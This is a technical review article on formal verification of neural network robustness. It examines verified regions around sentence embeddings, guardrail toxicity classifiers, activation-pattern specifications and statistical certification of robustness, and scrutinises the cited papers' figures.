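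The small cubes are easy to prove but contain almost nothing new. Making them ten times wider raises containment to 38.47%, but ERAN can no longer prove any of them. Clustering does not solve the problem either, since ERAN proved at most 1.33% of the clustered boxes across all the numbers of clusters Casadio and colleagues tried.

The boxes around word edits do better than the large cubes in both respects, with a similar average volume. Casadio and colleagues conclude that a region's shape matters as well as its size. Results from their second dataset, of medical questions, also support this. Boxes around sentences rewritten by a language model called Polyjuice had about the same containment as the large cubes (28.74% against 28.49%), but ERAN proved 50.09% of these boxes and 5.00% of the cubes.

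However, comparing average volumes can be misleading. In 30 dimensions, a box twice as wide in every direction has about a billion times the volume, so a few large boxes can determine the average. Many of the reworded boxes may be much smaller than the cubes, which would make them easier to verify. These figures therefore don't show how much of the reworded boxes' advantage comes from their shape rather than their size.

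### Tiny volumes can contain many sentences

The volumes of the cubes follow from their sides of length $2\varepsilon$ in 30 dimensions:

$$(2\times0.005)^{30}=10^{-60},\qquad (2\times0.05)^{30}=10^{-30}$$

The larger cubes have $10^{30}$ times the volume of the smaller ones but contain only about 20 times as many new sentences. Volume is therefore a very poor predictor of how many sentences a region will contain.

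Casadio and colleagues also measured the smallest box that encloses the whole dataset. Its volume is about $6\times10^{-5}$, which corresponds to an average side of 0.72. The larger cubes have sides of 0.1, about one seventh of that, so each fills about $10^{-26}$ of the enclosing box, and all of them together fill about $5\times10^{-23}$. The boxes around word edits together fill about $6\times10^{-23}$, yet they contain almost half of the generated sentences, because those sentences lie close to the training questions and most of the space is empty.

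### Two limits on the containment figures

The first limit is that the new sentences are edited copies of training sentences, not held-out data. A typical edit turns "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a robt?". Such a sentence starts near the centre of a region, whereas a real user might phrase the question unlike anything in the training data. The comparison also favours the boxes around word edits, because six of the 11 kinds of edit in the generated set are the kinds used to build those boxes.

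The second limit is that the figures count every box, including the ones that no verifier proved. With ERAN, the cubes with $\varepsilon=0.05$ have a containment of 38.47%, but the proved cubes contain nothing because there are none. For the word edits, Marabou proved about 397 of the 3,400 boxes. If those boxes were typical, and each contained mainly edits of its own sentence, they would contain about 5.6% of the generated sentences:

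$$0.1169\times0.4767\approx0.056$$

Even that may be too high, because smaller boxes are easier to prove and contain fewer sentences.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the proved boxes. They drew new boxes around a mixture of letter edits, word edits and sentences rewritten by the language model Vicuna. Before the networks had any special training, Marabou proved 2.56% of the boxes for chatbot questions, and the proved boxes contained 2.85% of the reworded sentences. For medical questions, it proved 58.71% of the boxes, and these contained 58.82% of the reworded sentences.

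The two percentages in each pair are probably so close because the test was partly circular. The number of sentences counted, 44,013 for the chatbot data and 15,530 for the medical data, is exactly the number of rewordings generated to build the boxes. A box drawn around a set of sentences contains them, so verifying about 59% of the boxes would cover about 59% of those sentences even if no box contained anything new. These results are better evidence about the verification rate than about coverage of unseen data.

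### Training the network on the boxes

Casadio and colleagues then used adversarial training to try to make the boxes easier to verify. This method repeatedly searches each region for the point the network handles worst and adjusts the network to classify that point correctly. It usually searches cubes, with steps of equal size in every dimension. Their boxes are wider in some dimensions than in others, so they scaled the step in each dimension to the box's width in that dimension.

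They compared this with data augmentation, which adds reworded sentences to the training set. The table gives the results for the chatbot boxes built from word edits.

| Training method | Verification rate, ERAN | Verification rate, Marabou | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.80% | 11.69% | 93.57% |
| Adding word edits to the data | 0.24% | 11.30% | 94.59% |
| Adversarial, on cubes with $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 10.16% | 41.93% | 92.24% |
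| Adversarial, on boxes around word edits | 10.75% | 45.12% | 92.37% |

Adding sentences improved accuracy but did not make the network easier to verify. A network can classify each of seven sentences correctly and still make a mistake elsewhere in the box that contains them. Adversarial training nearly quadrupled Marabou's verification rate and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Casadio and colleagues attribute the success of this training mainly to the boxes built from reworded sentences. The chatbot results only weakly support this, because training on ordinary cubes achieved most of the same gain. The medical results are mixed. For the Polyjuice boxes, training on the boxes raised Marabou's verification rate from 61.57% to 82.24%, while training on cubes raised it only to 66.22%. But with ERAN, the network trained on cubes had a slightly higher rate, 59.76%, than the network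 trained on the boxes, 57.36%.

Even for networks trained on the larger regions, ERAN never proved more than 6% of the clustered boxes, and it never proved the single shrunk box. Training can increase the number of boxes that a verifier proves, but not the number of sentences in each box, because the boxes stay where they are. For the word edits, training would raise the rough estimate of containment in proved boxes from 5.6% to about 21.5%.

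The choice of verifier mattered almost as much. On the medical network trained with Polyjuice boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the boxes, Marabou 82.24% and ERAN 57.36%. CORA, another tool based on abstract interpretation, proved 29.10% of the boxes, but 55.73% when Casadio and colleagues replaced them with zonotopes, which fit more closely around the sentences.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) extends this kind of training to boxes that do not depend on data points. Engineers can define such boxes directly when each input has a physical meaning. For ACAS Xu, a rule might be that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously close. A proof for the rule's full range of sensor readings then applies to every new situation in that range. Nobody can write a comparable range of numbers for "all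 questions about whether this is a robot", so for text the regions must still come from examples.

### Sentences that fall into the wrong box

Building larger regions from examples also risks including sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues tested for this by editing sentences from the other class and checking whether any edited version fell inside a proved box. In the worst result, three of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained such a sentence. Marabou had proved only about 744 of those boxes, so the rate among proved boxes was closer to 0.4%. One of the sentences was "You a chump", an edit of "Are you a chump?". They found no such errors in the medical data.

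The test also misses errors that arise when rewording changes what a question means. Two people checked 50 chatbot sentences rewritten by Vicuna. One judged that 20% no longer fitted their original label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. When such a sentence helps to define a box, it stretches the box towards the wrong meaning. The sentence is then counted as a success in the containment figure, and the error test excludes it because it came from the right class. The sample was small and the two people often disagreed about individual sentences, so the true rate is uncertain, but it could be far higher than 0.4%.

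### A test with held-out prompts

More recently, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, measured whether regions contained prompts that had not been used to build them. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen the text going into or out of a language model. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text.

Verifying such large networks from end to end is currently impractical. Kezins and colleagues instead drew boxes around the vectors that the model produces just before its final step, which is a weighted sum followed by a function that never decreases. The box rule for an affine layer gives the exact minimum of the sum over each box, so the check is sound and complete for the final step.

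The boxes were built from 9,900 toxic prompts and tested on another 100 toxic and 100 harmless ones. A single rotated box contained 83% of the held-out toxic prompts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Splitting the data into clusters reduced the GPT-2 figure to about 61% and raised the Llama figure to at most 28%.

Kezins and colleagues explain the low Llama figure by saying that the model spreads toxic prompts over a wide area. Simple counting may explain much of it. A new prompt falls outside the box if it sets a new maximum or minimum in any coordinate. For one coordinate, the chance of beating 9,900 earlier prompts drawn from the same source is 2 in 9,901. With $d$ coordinates, the chance of staying inside is therefore at least:

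$$1-\frac{2d}{9901}$$

The calculation gives 84% for the standard GPT-2 model, which has 768 coordinates, and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. The observed figures of 83% and 23% are close. The calculation does not account for the rotation's dependence on the data, but it suggests that using many more examples would raise containment for Llama.

More examples would not make the boxes easier to verify, and Kezins and colleagues could not verify any of them. For every classifier, every box contained a point that the classifier would label harmless. One possible reason is that a box around all known toxic prompts includes any that the classifier gets wrong. But the proofs also failed when they lowered the threshold so that the classifier caught every toxic prompt in the evaluation set.

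High dimensions make such failures likely. The lowest score in a box occurs at the corner where every coordinate takes its worst value. If the coordinates vary independently and matter equally, the score at that corner of a 768-dimensional box is about 48 standard deviations below the average, so real prompts would almost never come near it. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn the points they found back into text, so it is unclear whether any real prompt would cause these failures.

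For GPT-2, a successful proof would have been undesirable because roughly half of the harmless test prompts also fell inside the box. A classifier that provably labelled the whole box toxic would have blocked those prompts.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a mixture of bell curves fitted to the toxic prompts. They report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. These are probabilities, not guarantees, and they depend on how well the curves describe toxic prompts.

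## Can activation patterns define larger verified regions?

Researchers define balls and boxes without regard to how the network processes the inputs inside them. Two handwritten 1s can lie far apart in the input space and still activate nearly the same neurons. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues therefore defined regions by the states of neurons instead of by distance. These regions covered 84% of the test images of the digit 1, while balls around the training images covered none.

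### Reading a pattern off the network

A neuron activation pattern consists of two lists, the neurons that must be on ($A$) and the neurons that must be off ($D$). A ReLU neuron is on if its input $z$ is positive. Neurons on neither list may be in either state. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in the required state, so the pattern defines this region:

$$R=\{x\in X:\; z_k(x)>0 \text{ for } k\in A,\;\; z_k(x)\le 0 \text{ for } k\in D\}$$

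With both lists empty, $R$ is the whole input space. Each added condition either shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged.

To find a pattern for a label, Geng and colleagues run all the training images with that label through the network. If $p_k$ is the share of these images for which neuron $k$ is on, the lists are:

$$A=\{k: p_k\ge\delta\},\qquad D=\{k: p_k\le 1-\delta\}$$

At $\delta=0.99$, a neuron is listed only if it has the same state for at least 99% of the images. The threshold must be above 0.5, because otherwise a neuron could be on both lists.

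Because $\delta$ applies to each neuron separately, far fewer than 99% of the images may follow the whole pattern. The patterns for a network with 1,024 neurons set conditions on more than 700 of them. If each condition failed on a random 1% of images, fewer than one image in a thousand would satisfy them all. In fact, more than 70% of images do, presumably because many conditions hold for almost every image and unusual images break many conditions at once.

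### Regions that are not boxes

For example, in the two-neuron network $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on the unit square, the pattern "second neuron on" defines the triangle where $x_1>x_2$. The largest box that fits inside this triangle covers only half of its area.

Geng and colleagues illustrate the idea with six neurons and 20 points on a plane, ten green and ten red. The network classifies all 20 correctly, and the points produce five combinations of neuron states:

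| Label | States of neurons 1 to 6 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Green | on, off, off, on, off, on | 8 |
| Green | on, on, off, on, off, on | 2 |
| Red | on, on, off, off, on, off | 7 |
| Red | off, on, off, off, on, off | 2 |
| Red | on, on, off, off, on, on | 1 |

Only neuron 2's state differs among the green points, so the green pattern requires neurons 1, 4 and 6 to be on and neurons 3 and 5 to be off. Among the red points, the states of neurons 1 and 6 differ, so the red pattern requires neurons 2 and 5 to be on and neurons 3 and 4 to be off. (The paper swaps the red states of neurons 4 and 5, and no red point would follow the pattern as printed.) Neuron 4 must be on for green and off for red, so no point can follow both patterns.

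One green point lies very close to the edge of the green region. As a box around this point grows, it soon crosses the edge into an area that neither pattern covers and that may contain an adversarial example. A verifier can therefore prove only a small box around the point, although the green region extends much further in other directions.

An activation pattern that fixes the state of every neuron defines a convex region with flat sides. Leaving some neurons free joins several of these regions, so the combined region can be non-convex, unlike a box or ball.

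### Why fixed neurons make the proof easier

A pattern settles in advance whether each listed neuron is on or off, so the verifier does not have to approximate that neuron or split on it. For a neuron with output $v=\max(0,z)$, Geng and colleagues replace this equation with linear constraints:

$$\text{on: } v=z,\; z\ge0\qquad\qquad \text{off: } v=0,\; z\le0$$

Fixing every neuron's activation state leaves only linear constraints, as *E-Globe* (2026) proves for a related verifier, but most patterns leave some neurons free. One pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 of 1,024 neurons, which cuts the worst case from $2^{1024}$ combinations to $2^{279}$. That is still too many to check one by one, but a solver can rule out many at once.

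Branch and bound also fixes whether neurons are active or inactive, but it then has to prove the opposite case as well. A proof for an activation pattern covers only the inputs that match the pattern, so much of the reduction in computation comes from proving a weaker result.

The proofs use a constraint solver, Marabou, rather than abstract interpretation. Marabou extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation, to handle ReLUs. It searches for an input that follows the pattern but gets a different label, and the proof is complete when it has shown that no such input exists.

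Geng and colleagues describe patterns as a form of abstract interpretation, because a pattern replaces each neuron's exact value with a coarse state. "On" represents every positive number, and a free neuron represents every possible value. This fits the general idea of computing with sets, but a pattern describes which inputs the claim covers, whereas a zonotope describes the values the network can compute from them. A tool based on zonotopes could also use the neurons that a pattern fixes. Two states may be too coarse for some proofs, since 0.01 and 100 both count as "on". Geng and colleagues suggest splitting the positive values at 1.

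### The 84% figure concerns one digit

The main MNIST experiment used a network with four layers of 256 neurons and a limit of ten minutes per query. At $\delta=0.99$, Marabou proved that every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 gets the label 1, no matter how far the input is from a training image. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1.

The choice of $\delta$ matters a great deal:

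| $\delta$ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it | Proof for the digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99.0%) | 8 | Fails, with counterexamples |
| 0.99 | 959 (84.5%) | 0 | Holds for the whole input space |
| 0.95 | 456 (40.2%) | 0 | Follows from the proof at 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11.1%) | 0 | Follows from the proof at 0.99 |

Lowering $\delta$ adds neurons to the lists, which makes the region smaller and the proof easier. At $\delta=1.0$, nearly every image of a 1 follows the pattern, but so do adversarial examples. Even within a distance of 0.2 from one training image, Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern but that the network labels as 0, 2, 8 and 9.

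Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1. For the other digits at $\delta=0.99$, between 71% and 82% of test images follow their own digit's pattern, but following an unproved pattern doesn't guarantee an input's label. The pattern for 9 doesn't guarantee the label 9, because Marabou found an input that follows it and that this network labels 4.

The proved region therefore covers 959 of the 10,000 test images, or 9.6%. Proofs for all ten patterns would have raised coverage to about 78%.

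A further proof, which does apply to all ten digits, shows that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at $\delta=0.99$. At $\delta=1.0$, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that followed both patterns for any pair of digits.

### Larger balls with the adversarial examples cut out

When a pattern's region is too large to verify, a verifier can check only the inputs that also lie within a ball. Geng and colleagues tried this on seven MNIST queries from the 2021 competition whose balls contain known adversarial examples. At $\delta=1.0$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, Marabou proved one of the seven. With $\delta=0.99$, it proved all seven at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and six at $\varepsilon=0.3$. For the exception, an image of a 9, Marabou ruled out three wrong labels, timed out on five and found a counterexample for the last.

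The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. The convolutional network had 2,568 ReLUs, and each query concerned only one of the nine wrong labels. No pattern existed at $\delta=1.0$. The table gives the number of proofs for seven images with known adversarial examples.

| Radius | $\delta=0.99$ | $\delta=0.95$ | $\delta=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.012$ | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| $\varepsilon=0.024$ | 2 | 2 | 5 |
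| $\varepsilon=0.12$ | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Geng and colleagues stress the bottom right figure because 0.12 is ten times the usual radius. Marabou found counterexamples for the other four images at that setting. The patterns at $\delta=0.90$ may also contain very few real images, since only 778 of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow their own digit's pattern at that threshold.

None of these proofs makes the network more robust. The ball still contains adversarial examples that the network misclassifies, but the proofs don't cover them because they don't match the activation pattern.

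### What a proved pattern leaves open

The pattern comes from the same network that the proof is supposed to assess. Marabou proved that inputs which the network processes like typical 1s get the label 1, which is weaker than proving that 1s get the label 1. If every training image of a 1 carried a faint watermark and the network had learned to detect it, the watermark would help determine the pattern, and the proof could still succeed. Geng and colleagues call the proved pattern "a reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1", but 16% of the 1s in the test set do not satisfy it. The region probably also contains images that nobody would read as a 1.

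Images labelled as other digits can also follow a pattern. Across all ten patterns, there were 208 such cases at $\delta=1.0$ and 24 at $\delta=0.99$. Geng and colleagues show several, including one labelled 7 that looks like a 1, and argue that the dataset's labels are wrong. That is plausible for the images they show. But if an image's label is right, a proof for the pattern guarantees that the network misclassifies that image.

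The most serious gap is that the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the pattern, and an attacker can move an image there. The training image of a 1 with adversarial examples at a distance of 0.2 follows the pattern, but those adversarial examples don't, so the network remains easy to fool near an image that the proved region covers. For a single image, following a proved pattern is weaker evidence of local robustness than having a verified perturbation ball.

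### Checking membership at run time

An application can check whether each input follows the pattern. Classifying the input already requires one forward pass, which computes the state of every neuron, so the check adds only a comparison with the two lists. The application could then accept labels only for inputs that follow a proved pattern and pass everything else to a person. If an attacker pushed an image out of the pattern, the application would reject the label instead of accepting a wrong one.

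This handles inputs outside the pattern well, but it makes the proof less important. The forward pass also gives the label, so even without a proof, the application could reject any input that follows the pattern for 1 but gets another label. The proof shows before deployment that this conflict will never occur. Whether the accepted label is correct is still a statistical question. The best evidence is that all 959 test images that followed the proved pattern were 1s.

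In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues tested such a check on VGG-19, an image classifier. They found patterns for five classes of photographs but could not verify them because the network was too large. They then took correctly classified images that followed the right pattern and used two standard attacks to generate 100 adversarial examples for each. None of the adversarial examples followed the pattern.

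Those attacks try to change the label without trying to preserve the neuron states. An attacker who knew the pattern could search for an input that changes the label and still matches the pattern. Marabou ran essentially that search on MNIST and found such inputs for the pattern for 1 at $\delta=1.0$ and the pattern for 9 at $\delta=0.99$. A perfect score against ordinary attacks is therefore encouraging but doesn't show that an unproved pattern is safe.

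### Removing the conditions that the proof does not need

Choosing a single $\delta$ is a crude way to decide which neurons matter. At $\delta = 0.99$, the pattern for label 1 includes conditions on 745 neurons, and many of these exclude real images without helping the proof. Geng and colleagues therefore looked for minimal patterns, in which removing any condition would make the proof fail. A label can have several minimal patterns of different sizes.

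They compared three methods, all of which start from the pattern at $\delta=0.99$:

- **One neuron at a time.** Remove a condition and run Marabou again. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, put the condition back.
- **Random batches.** Remove many conditions at once, and keep the smaller pattern if Marabou can prove it.
- **Attacks first.** Generate adversarial examples and keep only the conditions that at least one of them breaks, then run Marabou on the result.

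The third method works because each adversarial example shows which conditions exclude it. Suppose a pattern requires neurons 1 and 4 to be on and neuron 2 to be off. If an adversarial example has neuron 1 on and neurons 2 and 4 off, only the condition on neuron 4 excludes it, so that condition has to stay. If an example violates two conditions, the method keeps both, although one might be enough.

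The results for the digits 0, 1 and 4, in that order, were:

| Method | Neurons listed | Runs of Marabou | Test images of the digit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751, 745, 712 | 1 each | 71.51%, 70.11%, 75.24% |
| One neuron at a time | 480, 491, 506 | 751, 745, 712 | 98.78%, 98.59%, 97.45% |
| Random batches | 532, 559, 562 | 33, 27, 25 | 93.01%, 93.68%, 93.64% |
| Attacks first | 618, 630, 699 | 15, 18, 21 | 81.32%, 85.51%, 84.12% |

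The second row is a large improvement. Raising $\delta$ to 1.0 had produced a pattern that covered 99% of the 1s but contained counterexamples. Removing conditions one by one gives nearly the same coverage, and the pattern is still verified. Together the three patterns cover about 3,040 images, or 30% of the test set. The method is slow, though. At up to five minutes per run, 745 runs for one digit could take 62 hours. A condition kept because of a timeout may be unnecessary, so the resulting pattern isn't always minimal.

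Some of the figures need caution. The original pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of test images here but 84% in the earlier work, although both use $\delta=0.99$ and a four-layer network of the same size. The longer version of the paper also counts a pattern as verified if the proof holds only inside a perturbation ball, so a test image could follow a verified pattern and still lie outside the proved region. Geng and colleagues also list results for the other seven digits, but for six of them the figures for the one-at-a-time method exactly repeat those for 0, 1 or 4. One of the six is 9, whose original pattern had a counterexample in the earlier work. The evidence for 0, 1 and 4 is therefore much better than the evidence for all ten digits.

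A smaller experiment gives results for every class. The network had four layers of 32 neurons and sorted breast cancer samples into two classes with 95.61% accuracy. Removing unnecessary conditions cut the two patterns from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, and raised their coverage of test samples from about 81% to 95.35% and 94.37%. A proved region can contain a sample of its own class only if the network classifies that sample correctly, so accuracy sets an upper limit on coverage, and these patterns come very close to it.

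Geng and colleagues also estimate that the minimal MNIST patterns have $10^6$ to $10^9$ times the volume of the originals. With 784 pixels, a region needs to be only 2.7% wider in each direction to have $10^9$ times the volume. The method measures how far the region extends along each pixel separately, so the box built from these lengths can include points outside the region.

Area is easier to interpret with two inputs. On the two-dimensional slice of ACAS Xu, boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the "weak left" area, while a pattern learned from the same points covered 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.36%, or 32.43% after unnecessary conditions were removed. The published version gives 21.37% and 54.43% for the last two figures. Patterns cover more area than boxes in both versions, but how much more is uncertain.

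### Rules about a single layer

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns several patterns per label, each from one layer. The tool records the neurons' values for the training data and trains a decision tree to predict the network's label from them. Each path through the tree that leads to a single label becomes a pattern. Its conditions can be numerical limits on the neurons' values as well as "on" or "off". Marabou then tries to prove that every input that satisfies the pattern gets the predicted label.

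For MNIST, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule holds for 78% of the held-out 5s that the network classifies correctly, but it proves less than the result for the digit 1 because it concerns the last layer, whose ten neurons are the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and limits eight of the other nine scores to at most 1,778.3. The rule itself therefore puts the score for 5 above those eight, and only the comparison with 9 requires a proof about the network. The proof also applies only within the range of pixel and neuron values seen in the matching training images, so it may cover fewer than 78% of the held-out images.

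A rule about an earlier layer is less circular but harder to prove. For the digit 2, Gopinath and colleagues' rule about a hidden layer of 32 neurons holds for only 18% of the held-out images. Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong labels and timed out on the other three, taking 20 minutes in all.

They also applied the tool, without proofs, to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They wanted rules to predict at run time whether CLIP had classified a picture of a car or truck correctly. The best rule for correct answers was right every time on the training data but only 67% of the time on held-out images. The published percentages imply that CLIP had classified 100 of the 149 held-out images correctly, which is also 67%, so the rule did no better than assuming that CLIP was always correct. There were only about 350 training images, with 263,168 neuron values each, so a decision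 tree can easily find rules that fit them by chance.

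## What can a sample of local proofs say about all the data?

Geng and colleagues verified a region for the digit 1 that contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit. The proof guarantees the network's label for every image in the region, but it doesn't show what share of future images will fall there, which only sampling can estimate.

Suppose the region existed before anyone looked at the test images, and the images are independent draws from the same source as future 1s. Each image then falls inside the region with the same unknown probability, which statisticians call the region's mass. With $\hat p=959/1135=0.845$ and $n=1135$, the usual 95% interval for the mass is:

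$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.845\pm0.021$$

So about 82% to 87% of future 1s should fall in the region and get the label 1. The 95% confidence level means that, across many test sets, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way contain the true mass. For all ten digits together, 959 of 10,000 images gives an interval from 9.0% to 10.2%.

The formula fails when no test point falls inside the region, because the interval then has zero width. The probability that $n$ independent draws all miss a region of mass $m$ is $(1-m)^n$, which is 5% when $m$ is about $3/n$. None of the 10,000 MNIST test images fell in the balls of radius 0.05 around the training images, so with 95% confidence those balls hold less than 0.03% of the data.

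### Reused test sets and changed data

The interval is too optimistic if someone uses the test images to choose the region. Suppose an engineer tries 20 regions, each with a true mass of 84%, and reports the one that covers the most test images. If the errors in the 20 estimates are independent, the highest estimate will average about 86%.

The engineer can remove this bias by using a fresh test set, or keep the old one and widen the intervals. Geng and colleagues, for example, measured coverage at four thresholds for their patterns. Calculating each of the four intervals at the 98.75% level is enough to give 95% confidence that all four are correct. This widens the interval above from ±2.1 to ±2.7 percentage points.

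A change in the data is harder to correct for. The total variation distance $\Lambda$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If future digits come from a source at a distance of 0.1 from the old one, the region's mass could be 10 percentage points lower, so the interval's lower end drops from 82% to 72%. More test images from the old source don't reduce this 10-point drop, and $\Lambda$ is very difficult to measure for images.

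### Certified accuracy is also an estimate

Certified accuracy uses a different ball for each test point, but the same calculation works because the radius, verifier and time limit are the same for every point. Each test image is an independent trial that either passes or fails. For the two CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification competition, the 95% intervals for certified accuracy are 65.1% to 67.0% and 59.3% to 61.2%.

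These intervals cover only sampling error. The verifier's timeouts create far more uncertainty about the networks' true robustness than the choice of images does.

Certified accuracy also gives a weaker guarantee than test-set coverage. If a new image falls inside a region that a verifier has already proved, its label is guaranteed without running the verifier again. A certified accuracy of 66% only means that we can expect the verifier to succeed on about 66% of new images, and someone has to run it on a particular image to find out whether that image is one of them.

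### How far the robustness extends

A pass at one radius doesn't show how much larger the radius could be, and a fail doesn't show how much smaller it would have to be. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, describe an alternative by Ruan and colleagues, who define global robustness as an average. If $r(x)$ is the largest radius at which the network is robust around $x$, the average safe radius over a test set $T$ is:

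$$\bar r=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}r(x)$$

Ruan and colleagues define global robustness as the average, over a test dataset, of the largest radius around each input that contains no adversarial examples, and they calculate lower and upper bounds on this average. Levy and colleagues point out that this differs from the common definitions of global robustness, which require the same radius everywhere.

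The average certified radius quickly becomes more precise as the sample grows. *PROVEN* (2018) reports an average of about 0.026 for an MNIST network. Over 100 random samples, this average had a standard deviation of 0.00165 with 10 images per sample and 0.00054 with 100 images per sample. Ten times as many images made it about three times as precise, as expected from the square root in the interval formula.

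But the average safe radius doesn't show whether some inputs are fragile. A network with a safe radius of 0.05 for every image has about the same average as one with a radius of 0.1 for half of them and almost zero for the rest.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the whole distribution of critical radii. An image's critical radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ at which a complete verifier proves the ball robust. For each correctly classified image, they searched for it among 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399. A proof at one radius covers every smaller one, and a counterexample rules out every larger one, so they could repeatedly divide the remaining range and needed only about 12 verifier runs per image. When timeouts left a gap of undecided radii, they recorded the largest proved radius below the gap, which is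 a lower bound on the critical radius.

One study measured the robustness of 12 MNIST networks on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. The results show that one radius is not enough to compare networks, because their ranking can change with the radius. At $\varepsilon=0.012$, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At $\varepsilon=0.04$, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

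For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between training and test images. They conclude that it should be possible to determine a network's robustness without evaluating many inputs.

The data support that conclusion only loosely, because samples of 100 images can miss large differences. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. With 100 images in each group, the gap must be about 19 percentage points to be significant. If a network were robust at some radius for 70% of training images but only 55% of test images, the test would probably miss the difference. The fitted curve is also least reliable for the most fragile images, since a sample of 100 has a 37%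 chance of containing none of the weakest 1%.

The log-normal shape did not hold for most of the adversarially trained networks. For CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to produce reliable distributions.

It is safer not to assume a shape. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin that holds at every radius simultaneously. With 95% confidence, the observed share of images below any radius differs from the true share by at most:

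$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

This is 13.6 percentage points for 100 images and 1.4 for 10,000.

### One sample for every radius and confidence level

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, give a similar guarantee that also takes the network's confidence into account. They want inputs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least $\kappa$ to have a safe radius of at least $\rho$. Athavale and colleagues require this of every possible input, but Blohm and colleagues allow a small share of the data to violate it. Their method has four steps:

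1. Draw $s$ independent inputs from the data distribution.
2. For each input, record the network's confidence and ask a "robustness oracle" for the safe radius. The oracle can be a verifier or an attack.
3. Plot each input as a point, with its radius on one axis and its confidence on the other. For any choice of $\rho$ and $\kappa$, the violations occupy one corner of the plot, where the radius is below $\rho$ and the confidence is at least $\kappa$.
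4. If a corner contains no sampled points, conclude that its mass is below a small number $\beta$.

The last step is valid only if the sample hits every corner that has a mass of $\beta$ or more. Mathematicians call such a sample an ε-net, where the ε is this mass and not a radius. A random sample is an ε-net with probability at least $1-\delta/2$ if:

$$s\ge\frac{2}{\beta\ln2}\left(\ln\frac{2}{\delta}+2\ln(2s)-\ln\left(1-e^{-s\beta/8}\right)\right)$$

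The 2 in front of $\ln(2s)$ is the VC dimension of the corners. The VC dimension measures how flexibly a family of shapes can separate points. It is 2 here because corners can pick out every subset of some pairs of points, but not of any set of three. Because the plot has only two axes, the number of pixels, classes or neurons does not affect the sample size.

For $\beta=0.0025$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives 31,635 inputs. About 2,100 would be enough for a single $\rho$ and $\kappa$ chosen in advance, so covering every combination takes about 15 times as many.

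The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an empty corner implies:

$$\Pr\big(r(X)<\rho\;\big|\;\text{confidence}(X)\ge\kappa\big)<\frac{\beta}{p_{\min}}$$

Here $r(X)$ is the radius that the oracle returns. Dividing by $p_{\min}$ turns a share of all data into a share of the confident inputs. The sample must show that at least a share $p_{\min}$ of the data has a confidence of $\kappa$ or more. If $p_{\min}$ is 5%, about 6.8% of the sampled inputs must reach this confidence, because the true share could be slightly lower than the observed one. The other half of $\delta$ covers the chance of error in this step.

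With these settings, the theorem limits the exceptions to 5% of the confident inputs. "Approximately" refers to this 5%, and "probably" to the 1% chance that the sample was misleading. The theorem assumes that the starting input is random, but it can allow for the worst perturbation of that input. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who also chooses the starting input, since that attacker can choose one of the exceptions. It also does not prove that the network is robust throughout the ball around any particular new input.

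### What the oracle proves

Blohm and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, a verifier based on linear bounds, for the samples of 31,635 images. It returns a proven safe radius for each image, and the true safe radius is at least that large. The local results are therefore proofs, and only their extension to the rest of the data is probabilistic.

They also ran a stricter version that limits the exceptions to 1%, with $\beta=0.0001$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$. This version required 989,534 images and used an attack as the oracle. An attack can miss closer adversarial examples, so the guarantee concerns only how far this attack has to move an input. The procedure does not prove that any ball is free of adversarial examples.

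Blohm and colleagues checked the bounds on 10,000 test images in 230 runs with 40 networks. They counted 211 runs as consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 are 8% of the runs, well above the 1% that $\delta$ allows.

Of those 19 runs, 17 used the attack. The other two used the verifier and may not be violations. In each run, the lowest radius in the sample at each level of confidence forms a staircase, and each step may have exceptions with a mass of up to $\beta$. For $\beta=0.0025$, that allows 25 exceptions per step among 10,000 test images, but the paper's criterion was 10. Both verifier runs had at least three steps, which allow at least 75 exceptions, and neither run had more than 44.

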